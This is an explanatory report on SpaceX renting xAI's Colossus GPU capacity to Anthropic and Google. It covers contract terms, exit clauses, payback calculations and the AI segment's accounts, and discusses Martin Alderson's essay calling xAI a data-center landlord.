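# Whether xAI is becoming a data-center landlord rather than a frontier AI lab

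## What is the claim that xAI has become a landlord?

xAI is Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence business. It makes Grok, a chatbot built on a family of large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write text of their own). Since February 2026 it has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. In May and June 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent a large part of xAI's computing capacity to two of Grok's competitors: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini. On 8 June the analyst Martin Alderson published an essay on the two deals, which concluded that xAI had begun to look like a property company that owns data centers and has an AI lab attached.

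### The company and its machines

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 12 researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI and the stated goal of understanding the universe, according to DIGITIMES. xAI released its first Grok model that November. In March 2025 it bought X, formerly Twitter, in an all-share deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. SpaceX, which Musk also controlled, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) gave the values as $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, whose investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses.

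In May Musk declared xAI dissolved as a separate company and began calling it SpaceXAI. SpaceX's accounts grouped Grok, the computing business and X into an "AI segment", which the company renamed Super Intelligence in the third quarter. Most people outside the company still use the name xAI.

xAI did own hardware. The most relevant chip here is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which suits AI models because it does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them. AI companies use GPUs for training and inference. In training, the developer builds a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. A large training run uses tens of thousands of GPUs that must stay synchronized, so the links between the chips matter too. Inference is running the finished model for its users. Each question to a chatbot takes a little computing,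 so demand for inference depends on how many users there are and how heavily they use the model. A company with an ambitious model and few users may need many GPUs for training and comparatively few for inference.

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the current state of the art. SpaceX counts itself as one. The glossary in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 3 June version of its share prospectus, defines a frontier model as a leading-edge language model "such as Grok".

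xAI's GPUs stand mainly at two sites. Colossus 1 occupies a former vacuum-cleaner factory in Memphis, Tennessee. A column in May, Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026), described racks of servers spread over an area larger than 13 football fields and drawing 300 megawatts of electricity. xAI built it in 2024 to train Grok. Colossus 2 is newer and consists of several data centers, in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX puts the two sites together at about 1 gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, of computing power. It brought the first cluster of Colossus 1 into service in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus 2 in 91. Both figures are for a first cluster, though people often repeat the 122 days as if it were the time taken to build all of Colossus 1.

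### How the rentals became public

Cursor, a San Francisco startup that makes AI software for programmers, was the first outside customer, and a small one. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply it with GPU capacity and took an option to buy the company. By then SpaceX had also filed confidentially to go public.

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The deal surprised people because Musk had called Anthropic "evil" in February. Musk now wrote that spending time with Anthropic's staff had reassured him. He also wrote, in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, that xAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that neither company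 gave a price, and outsiders underestimated it. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research told Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, that the deal would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year.

The real figure came out on 20 May, when SpaceX published its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and finances to potential investors. Fortune (2026) called it the first official look at SpaceX's finances. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted the relevant passage, which showed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, around four times Chkaiban's estimate. The agreements covered capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", so Anthropic had also taken capacity at the newer site, where, according to the same passage, xAI was training its next model, Grok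 5.

SpaceX disclosed the Google agreement in another filing on 5 June, a week before it expected its shares to start trading. Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) put the total at $30 billion. *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* (Moon, 2026) reported that Google wanted the extra capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses.

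SpaceX listed on 12 June. It sold shares at $135 each, which valued the company at $1.78 trillion, and the shares closed their second day of trading at $192.50, according to PitchBook (2026).

### Alderson's essay

Alderson wrote on 8 June, three days after the Google filing and four days before the listing. Many commentators at the time saw the rentals as a way to make SpaceX's accounts look better before the share sale. Alderson accepts that this may be part of the explanation but argues that there is more to it.

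The essay begins with the tenant, Anthropic, which could not meet demand for Claude in the months before the deal. The shortage was worst in the European afternoon, when both Europeans and Americans are at work. Anthropic responded by counting use between 1 pm and 7 pm GMT more heavily against subscribers' limits, hoping that some would move their work to quieter hours. Alderson argues that this can only help so much when total demand is growing as fast as Anthropic's, and that the company would eventually have to ration everyone and risk losing customers to Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's announcement of the Colossus 1 deal fits this account. The same day, it removed the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code, its programming tool, on its two main individual plans, and doubled subscribers' five-hour usage limits for the tool.

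Alderson calls the two deals, taken at face value, "ludicrously profitable" for xAI, and calculates that 18 months of rent would repay what the company had spent on building, before running costs and depreciation. Alderson attributes the whole $1.25 billion a month to the 220,000 GPUs of Colossus 1, but the prospectus amendment of 3 June puts the number at approximately 325,000, across both sites. The rent per GPU is therefore about a third lower than the essay implies, though the total rent is unchanged.

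Alderson then gives two reasons for not taking the deals at face value. Musk was in a bitter legal fight with OpenAI, and extra capacity for Anthropic puts pressure on OpenAI whether or not the rent makes commercial sense. Google is a major shareholder in SpaceX and stood to gain if a big contract raised the share price. Alderson accepts that there may be a lot of truth in both points, but responds that GPUs are in enormously short supply all the same. Alderson doesn't claim that the shortage rules out the suspected motives, and it could have been an ordinary commercial reason for the deals alongside them.

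Alderson is most favorable to xAI on the question of who can relieve the shortage. Data-center projects are running late nearly everywhere. Even OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, where Alderson says building rules are relaxed, was under threat from the conflict with Iran, whose drones had already hit other data centers there. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), know how to build at this scale but are used to taking many years, whereas Musk's companies usually work fast. Alderson cites Colossus 1, which was built in 122 days, and concludes that xAI has a serious competitive advantage that critics should not dismiss.

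Alderson writes that this leaves Grok in an "odd spot". A direct competitor was now renting capacity that xAI had meant for Grok's training and inference, which looked to Alderson like a serious retreat from trying to be a frontier lab. The essay also offers a milder explanation, that xAI may simply have built too much. If far fewer people used Grok than the company had planned for, it would have spare GPUs and might as well earn money from them while it kept trying to train a better model. Alderson does not choose between the two explanations and adds that the Cursor deal, which tied xAI to a maker of programming tools, made the situation even harder to interpret.

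Alderson concludes that all three explanations are true to some degree: there is some financial engineering, there is a severe shortage of computing power, and xAI is unusually good at building data centers. Alderson ends the essay by writing that xAI increasingly looks like "a datacentre REIT with a frontier lab attached", and not the reverse. A REIT, or real estate investment trust, is a company that owns property and makes its money from rent.

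Alderson says the success of the share sale will depend on how true each explanation is, but doesn't estimate how much each one contributes. The balance affects how long the rentals are likely to last. If the deals were mainly meant to make the accounts look better, the rentals should fade once the shares are sold. If the shortage is the main reason, they should last as long as it does. Skill at building data centers could support a rental business for much longer than either of the other two explanations would.

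It is also unclear whether xAI had built more capacity than Grok needed. Renting out GPUs sacrifices Grok's development for cash only if Grok's developers would otherwise have used them. The evidence available in early June was thin and mostly concerned Grok's customers. Chkaiban, for instance, estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, at a time when Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. That gap suggests that Grok needed little capacity for inference, but it is much weaker evidence of how many GPUs xAI could have used for training.

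Alderson was not the first to use this sort of language, which was already in circulation by June. On 7 May, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Roytburg wrote that Musk was turning from a contender in the model race into "the landlord of AI". The analysts in that article emphasized the coming share sale, since investors pay more for a cloud company than for a rocket company. In the same week Martin Peers, in *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm*, asked whether xAI was the next CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out GPUs). Peers was blunter than Alderson, writing that labs with leading models need all the capacity they can get and that xAI had some to rent out because Grok was not getting much traction. A week later Krietzberg (2026), in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, asked whether xAI was leaving the frontier race for neocloud services.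 Alderson's essay added a comparison of three explanations, without choosing one.

### Evidence since June

Alderson relied on a prospectus and a few weeks of news. Days later, on 12 June, Bloomberg reported that xAI had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok at all. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the report, the site held a mix of older and newer Nvidia chips, and slow connections hampered the plan to train Grok across Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Alderson's essay considers the possibilities that xAI was retreating or had surplus capacity, but not that the site may have suited a tenant better than its owner.

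As a listed company, SpaceX has also had to publish accounts, which show what the rentals bring in and what it spends on AI. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that most of SpaceX's money still came from launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. By 26 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that rent from the two AI companies made up more than half of the company's money.

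Reports from inside the company are harder to check because they rest mostly on unnamed sources. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* relied on such sources for its account of summer talks about leasing capacity to Microsoft as well. It portrayed Musk as reluctant to enter the neocloud business at first but later enthusiastic about it. Udinmwen wrote in November that Musk had warned engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, and had sidelined Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator.

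## What do the rental contracts promise, and how easily can they end?

SpaceX's two large rental contracts run until 2029, but either side can end them much sooner. The totals in the headlines cover the full term. SpaceX has not filed the Anthropic contracts with the regulator, so outsiders know their terms only from short summaries in SpaceX's filings and, since 26 October, from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale.

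### Anthropic's first agreements

SpaceX gave its fullest account of the terms in the 3 June version of its prospectus. The $1.25 billion a month covers the 325,000 GPUs and the CPUs, storage and networking they need. The fee was lower for May and June 2026, while SpaceX was still handing over capacity. Bloomberg puts the total at nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data.

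SpaceX's prospectus states the exit terms in a single sentence, which the company later revised. The 20 May version, which Willison quoted, reads: "The agreements may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice." Taken literally, this let either company give notice on the first day. On 28 May, Musk wrote on X that the deal was a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period on both sides, in a post reproduced in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) that compares the two companies' filings. In the 3 June version, SpaceX added that notice could be given only after an initial three-month period.

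Musk's 180 days roughly match the June wording, under which neither side can give notice for three months and ending the contract then takes 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore count on its GPUs, and SpaceX on its rent, until about early November 2026. The May version left out the three months without notice.

The word "lease" is more misleading, because a 180-day lease would end after 180 days unless both sides renewed it. The agreements in the prospectus need no renewal before 2029. If neither company does anything, Anthropic keeps paying the same rent, and a company that wants a different price has to give notice, or at least threaten to. Musk seems to have thought of the deal as a 180-day lease. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes a June post in which he wrote that the deal might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end.

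Musk also wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment, "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point". This is consistent with the prospectus, where SpaceX told investors that it could earn money from part of its capacity and still reassign that capacity to its own projects later. Musk had made the same point in the post of 28 May, about two weeks before the share sale. He had a reason to stress it, because the less flattering explanation was that Anthropic had refused to commit for longer.

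The short notice period also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. On 29 May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether SpaceX had considered filing them. A company normally need not file contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless its business is "substantially dependent" on them. SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that this exception did not apply. They wrote that either side could leave without penalty, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing power was so scarce. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this argument rests on the exit clause. The argument is harder to make now than in June, before Anthropic had paid much rent. Bloomberg has since identified Anthropic as the unnamed "Customer B" that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer,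 bringing in a third of revenue*).

### Google and the smaller customers

Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, for a total of about $30.4 billion over 33 payments. Before October 2026, it paid a reduced fee while SpaceX brought the 110,000 GPUs into service.

PYMNTS's *Google Agrees to Pay SpaceX $920 Million Monthly for AI Compute* describes some protection against delay that Google also negotiated. SpaceX had to provide the GPUs by 30 September. If it still hadn't a month later, Google could cancel or take whatever was ready at a lower fee. After 31 December 2026, either company can end the contract for any reason on 90 days' notice. A Google spokesperson told CNBC that the company wanted "bridge capacity" while demand for Gemini Enterprise exceeded its expectations, so Google seems to have seen the arrangement as temporary from the start.

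Some press reports in November put Google's fee at about $800 million a month instead of $920 million. The reason is unclear, but one guess is that SpaceX had handed over only some of the GPUs, which would reduce the fee to a figure like that under the late-delivery clause. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) and *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (EconoTimes, 2026), both published on 28 November, still give the original fee.

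SpaceX has also rented capacity to Reflection AI, a startup, under a contract with a similar exit clause. Its agreement with Cursor differed because it included an option to buy the company. If SpaceX had dropped the option, it would have owed Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and a further $8.5 billion under the computing agreement. SpaceX instead went ahead with the purchase for $60 billion.

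### How Anthropic's order grew

In September SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, confirmed another contract, worth $13.3 billion a year (about $1.11 billion a month) from December 2026. According to BASENOR's *SpaceX Lands $13.3B/Year AI Compute Deal Starting December 2026* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, this would raise SpaceX's rental income from $28 billion to $41.1 billion a year. The June contract with Anthropic, the Google contract and the new one make up all but about $1.8 billion of that total, so Reflection AI and any other tenants must pay comparatively little.

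The new contract was probably a larger order from Anthropic, not an order from a new customer. Later in September, Reuters obtained figures from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which put the company's SpaceX agreements at up to $84.5 billion. An article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, compared this with the roughly $45 billion known since May. The difference of about $40 billion is close to the $39.9 billion that the new contract would total over three years at $13.3 billion a year, and SpaceX has said its cloud contracts typically last three years. The starting date also fits, since Anthropic expected to receive the last of its SpaceX capacity in December. This isn't proof, but if the September customer was somebody else, Anthropic must have placed a separate order of almost exactly the same size at about the same time.

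Anthropic's order then grew again. In the registration statement of 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX between May and October. It had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, and would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, nearly two and a half times the June rate. The June and September contracts total $2.36 billion a month, so if the September contract was Anthropic's, the company must have added about another $740 million a month by late October.

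The end date may also have moved. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that by May 2029, when the June agreements were due to end, Anthropic would still have between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion of the $120.5 billion left to spend, depending on what it paid while capacity was still arriving. Spending the full amount would take until some time between late July and early December 2029. A three-year contract starting in December 2026 would end in that period, which makes a later end date more likely, but "up to" may just mean that the limit is higher than what Anthropic is expected to spend.

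SpaceX has disclosed less about the same agreements. None of its filings between the June prospectus and the end of October named Anthropic. In August it told shareholders that customers could generally give notice after an initial period of "a number of months". That wording fits both the three months in the June terms and the longer period Anthropic disclosed in October.

### When could the tenants leave?

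The earliest possible exit is later in Anthropic's October filing than in the June terms. The capacity is now split between two fixed periods, one ending in January 2027 and the other in March 2027. Neither company can cancel during these periods. Afterwards, either can cancel with 90 days' written notice.

Anthropic's access to some of its capacity could end as early as April 2027. Anthropic named only the months in which the fixed periods end. If the first period ends at the very beginning of January, the 90 days' notice could run out in the first days of April. If it runs to the end of January and Anthropic gives notice on 1 February, the notice runs out on 2 May. SpaceX can then switch the machines off or give them to someone else. Access to the rest could end at the end of May, or at the end of June if the second fixed period lasts through March.

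| Contract | Monthly fee | Runs until | First possible notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms of June 2026 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, terms of October 2026, first part | $3.1 billion for both parts together | 2029 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| Anthropic, terms of October 2026, second part | Included above | 2029 | March 2027 | End of May 2027 |
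| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

Google can also first exit at the start of April. In the worst case for SpaceX, both of its big tenants would give notice during the winter, and it would lose about $4 billion a month in rent by the summer of 2027.

SpaceX can therefore be sure of much less money than the totals suggest. If Anthropic left both parts at the earliest dates in the table, it would pay at most about $18.6 billion of the $120.5 billion, for the six months from December to May. SpaceX's accounts had already shown a similar gap. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that the cloud agreements signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, although that quarter's Anthropic and Google deals had a combined headline value of about $75 billion. This is probably because rent counts as contracted only for as long as the customer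 cannot leave.

This is an uncomfortable position for a landlord because the data centers will outlast the contracts even if every tenant stays for the full term, and the exit clauses allow the contracts to end much sooner. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, made this point in July.

### Would Anthropic leave?

Anthropic has a financial reason to end its agreements with SpaceX. In its amended prospectus of 2 November, it disclosed that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and that this "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". It intends to replace such capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX's largest customer paid it $5.03 billion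 in the same quarter. The newsletter assumes that Anthropic would end the SpaceX agreements first, because they are expensive and are the only ones Anthropic names that either party can end on 90 days' notice.

Anthropic is already arranging capacity that could replace what it rents from SpaceX. Its three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In July it announced a deal with the chipmaker AMD for up to two gigawatts, half of it due in the first six months of 2027, when the SpaceX contracts can first be ended. It has also begun a program called Anthropic Direct, which *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes as setting up its own data centers. Outside partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases what it needs from them. Rent under the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion before interest.

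Anthropic wants these sites partly because its cloud suppliers also build AI models and might put their own needs first. SpaceX could do the same, since it owns Grok and has told investors that it may take capacity back.

However, Anthropic may not receive all the capacity it has ordered. About $213.8 billion of its commitments either carry a right to cancel or depend on conditions such as the supplier securing money, a site or permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that sum after September 2027. A $34.9 billion commitment with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. SpaceX's machines, by contrast, are already running or close to it.

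The size of the order also makes it hard to end. A year of SpaceX capacity at the full rate costs about $37 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic will pay about $45.8 billion for all its firmly committed long-term capacity in the year to September 2027. Anthropic could hardly give up the whole SpaceX order in April without rationing its customers again, unless demand for Claude had fallen or the new sites were ready early.

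Anthropic's conduct so far suggests that it will return some machines and keep others. In late November the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its use of a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, according to the Chinese news report *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, from 钛媒体. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. The cluster equals about 15% of the GPUs in the June agreements and a smaller share of the enlarged order.

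SpaceX was already offering the cluster to new tenants for early 2027, which is sooner than the exit clause seems to allow. The chips may be covered by a separate arrangement that expires by then, or the two companies may have agreed on an early return.

The H200s are also the first real test of the claim SpaceX's lawyers made to the SEC in June, that the capacity would be easy to rent to another tenant. SpaceX was asking about 23% less than the going rate for such chips, according to the same report. It may well find a tenant at that price, but losing a tenant would then cost it money even if the machines never stood idle. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips for rent in the same weeks. If that surplus lasts into the spring, tenants will be in a stronger position when the fixed periods end.

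Google may rent more instead. According to Kowalski, Musk said in late November that Google wanted more SpaceX capacity, though Kowalski also noted that the existing contract lets Google leave in 2027. Musk is the seller, and his statement doesn't show that Google has signed for more. Still, if Google was asking for more in November, it is unlikely to be planning to give notice in January.

### Would SpaceX ask for its machines back?

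SpaceX can use the exit clause too. On 8 November the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that if new data centers became hard to build, SpaceX could cancel the contract and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to withdraw tax breaks for data centers and slow their construction. In Texas, where SpaceX also plans to build, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for a pause in approvals. Musk replied the same evening that the clause could also work against SpaceX, whose income would fall if computing power became plentiful and cheap, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

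Palihapitiya's plan depends on a shortage, but three weeks later the news was that rents were falling. The plan also assumes Anthropic has no other suppliers, which will be less true as each new site opens. A threat to cancel would be most effective in the spring and summer of 2027, after the fixed periods end and before most of Anthropic's conditional capacity is due. The threat would also carry some risk for SpaceX, because it would give Anthropic more reason to speed up work on its own data centers.

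SpaceX could also cancel in order to train or run Grok on the machines, which is the reason Musk gave for the short commitment. Under the June terms it could have given notice from August. Instead, within a few months of Musk's explanation, it rented Anthropic far more capacity and agreed to fixed periods that keep it from reclaiming any of the machines before April 2027 unless Anthropic agrees. In June SpaceX had assured investors that it had enough capacity for both its tenants and its own models. If that was true, the longer commitment does little harm to Grok, but if not, SpaceX chose rent over the freedom to take the machines back.

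## Does renting out the chips make money?

Renting out chips that xAI already owns almost certainly makes money. The chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, and they cost little to run compared with the rent. SpaceX is now also buying chips on a large scale to rent out, which is riskier because it has to recover the purchase price before its tenants leave or the chips go out of date.

### Alderson's payback calculation

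Alderson adds up the monthly fees in the May contract with Anthropic ($1.25 billion) and the June contract with Google ($920 million), and compares the total with a building cost of about $40 billion. At $2.17 billion a month, the rent would repay that cost in a little over 18 months.

The $40 billion probably overstated the cost of the machines the tenants were renting. In its prospectus, SpaceX reported $26.5 billion of capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips) from the start of 2023 to the end of March 2026. The rent would repay that in about 12 months. Spending in the second quarter brought the total to $42.4 billion, close to Alderson's figure. But these totals include the machines that xAI kept for Grok, which earn no rent, so in this respect the calculation understates the return on the rentals.

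Its timing is more favorable, because it assumes both tenants pay in full from the first month. Anthropic's full monthly fees began in July 2026 and Google's in October. Counting only those fees, the rent reaches $40 billion in late February 2028, after about 20 months.

Alderson leaves out running costs but estimates the electricity bill in a footnote. A site that draws 300 megawatts all year uses about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the industrial price in Tennessee, that costs about $160 million, or 1% of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic pays. Colossus mostly runs on its own gas turbines, and Alderson estimates that their fuel costs about $90 million a year.

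Alderson is right that electricity is a minor cost. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares the rent for 325,000 GPUs with the cost of powering only the 220,000 at Colossus 1. The rest are at Colossus 2, where SpaceX's figures imply about 2 kilowatts per GPU. Including them raises total power to about 500 megawatts and the electricity bill to about $260 million, still less than 2% of the rent. The $90 million for fuel also leaves out the cost of the turbines.

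Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gave a far shorter payback period of less than a month. It used a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which an earlier draft of the prospectus gave for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. Those clusters together have 430 megawatts of computing power, so at that price they cost about $1.2 billion, slightly less than one month of Anthropic's rent.

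However, the two clusters contain 220,000 GPUs, so $1.2 billion works out to only about $5,300 per GPU, including its share of the building. Nvidia's newest chips cost several times as much. The $2.7 million almost certainly leaves out the chips, which are most of what a tenant is paying for. Alderson's 18 months is the more realistic estimate.

### What if the chips age quickly or the tenants leave?

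Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years its owner expects to use it. It affects how much of each year's rent is profit, but it doesn't lengthen the payback period, because the $40 billion already includes the full price of the chips.

SpaceX writes off most of its assets in equal yearly amounts. If everything in the $40 billion lasted five years, depreciation would be $8 billion a year. At the fees Alderson used, the two contracts bring in $26 billion a year, which would leave $18 billion before running costs and interest. If everything lasted only three years, depreciation would be $13.3 billion a year, leaving $12.7 billion. These figures are rough because buildings last much longer than chips, but the rentals look very profitable either way, as long as the tenants keep paying.

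Both tenants can leave and stop paying in the spring of 2027. The table uses the same fees and, for simplicity, dates any departure to the end of March.

| What happens | When the rent reaches $40 billion |
|---|---|
| Both tenants stay | Late February 2028 |
| Both leave, and new tenants immediately pay a quarter less | Early June 2028 |
| Both leave, the chips stand idle for six months, and new tenants then pay half as much | July 2029 |
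| Both leave and nobody replaces them | Never: SpaceX has received about $16.8 billion |

An early departure would therefore do little harm if SpaceX found new tenants quickly. Renting to them at a 25% discount would delay the payback by only three or four months. A long gap followed by a steep fall in rents would be much worse, because the chips would keep ageing. By July 2029, the chips xAI installed at Colossus 1 in 2024 would be about five years old and might not be worth renting.

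The higher price of short-term capacity compensates SpaceX for this risk. It lets SpaceX recover its costs sooner, but SpaceX has to find new customers more often.

### The AI segment's accounts

SpaceX reports the rentals only as part of its AI segment, which also includes Grok, X and, since the third quarter, Cursor. The prospectus gives the segment's figures for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue and capital expenditure.

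| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | –$6.36 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.82 billion | –$2.47 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.56 billion | –$1.26 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.56 billion | +$0.43 billion | $16.4 billion |

The AI segment's third-quarter operating profit of $431 million fits the results for the whole company. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts SpaceX's total operating profit at $2.79 billion. The Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, earned $2.37 billion of that. AI and the rocket business together therefore earned about $420 million, so the rocket business must have come close to breaking even.

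SpaceX could report an operating profit on AI while spending far more than it took in, because capital expenditure reduces operating profit only gradually, as depreciation. From January 2025 to September 2026, SpaceX spent $52.7 billion on long-lived assets for AI, while its AI segment had about $14 billion of revenue and operating losses of $9.7 billion. SpaceX has yet to record most of the $52.7 billion as an expense.

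SpaceX also reported a second-quarter profit of $1.15 billion for the segment, measured as adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation and staff pay in shares, among other things. This makes it a poor guide to a rental business, whose largest cost is usually depreciation, the declining value of what it rents out.

#### How much of this comes from rent?

SpaceX gave a rare breakdown of the segment's revenue for the second quarter. New cloud services agreements brought in about $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion total, so everything else brought in a little under $1 billion.

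The third-quarter figures don't list rent separately. SpaceX reported $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", a category that combines rent with subscriptions to Grok and X, data licensing and $608 million from Cursor. If subscriptions and data licensing brought in about as much as in the second quarter, rent came to roughly $6 billion. That estimate is reasonable, because Anthropic alone accounted for about $5 billion.

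Rent of $6 billion would be about 41% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue. Udinmwen reported in November that rent from Anthropic and Google made up more than half of the company's revenue, so that estimate was probably too high. It may have come from the share for the whole AI segment, which was 52%.

The profit on the rentals is even harder to work out. Between the second and third quarters, the segment's revenue rose by $5 billion, mostly from rent, but its operating result improved by only $1.7 billion. The extra $3.3 billion of costs includes Cursor's expenses and any increase in SpaceX's spending on Grok, and the accounts do not separate these from the cost of serving tenants. The figures therefore don't establish whether the rentals are much less profitable than Alderson's calculation suggests.

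Before the rentals began, SpaceX counted much of the depreciation on its GPUs as research and development, because xAI was using them to build Grok. GPU depreciation added $908 million to the segment's research costs in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier. SpaceX would have incurred this cost even if the chips had been idle, so renting out chips that Grok did not need reduced the segment's losses by almost the whole rent. When SpaceX buys a new chip for a tenant, however, the chip's full cost has to be subtracted from the rent.

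#### Is the rent keeping up with the spending?

Anthropic's later orders shorten the payback. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, Anthropic and Google will together pay about $4 billion a month, which would repay the $52.7 billion in 13 months. This is close to what SpaceX's executives promised in August, when they said that each AI investment pays for itself within a year, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026).

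That calculation assumes SpaceX stops spending, which it doesn't plan to do. Capital expenditure on AI averaged about $5.5 billion a month in the third quarter, more than the two tenants will pay even at the full rate. In August, Johnsen, the finance chief, told investors to expect similar spending in each of the next two quarters, according to Fortune (2026). Another quarter at this level would bring the total since January 2025 to about $69 billion by the end of 2026.

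SpaceX can afford this for some time. Peers reported in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that it used $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, twice its revenue. But it ended June with about $100 billion in cash and securities, mostly from selling shares and bonds. That would last about six quarters at the same rate, and rental income has risen a great deal since June.

### Who owns the chips?

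SpaceX also rents some of its own computing equipment, which a subsidiary of xAI leases from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board and is a close friend of Musk. Valor is also one of SpaceX's largest shareholders. Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) put its stake at 4%, while Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, gave 7.3%. Share counts in the prospectus suggest that both are right, because Valor held about 7.3% of the Class A shares, which made up a little over half of all SpaceX shares.

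The xAI subsidiary signed the first lease in October 2025 and two more in January and April 2026. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the leases require payments of $6.99 billion, $6.63 billion and $6.59 billion, or $20.2 billion in total. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, so Valor can still collect if the xAI subsidiary runs out of money.

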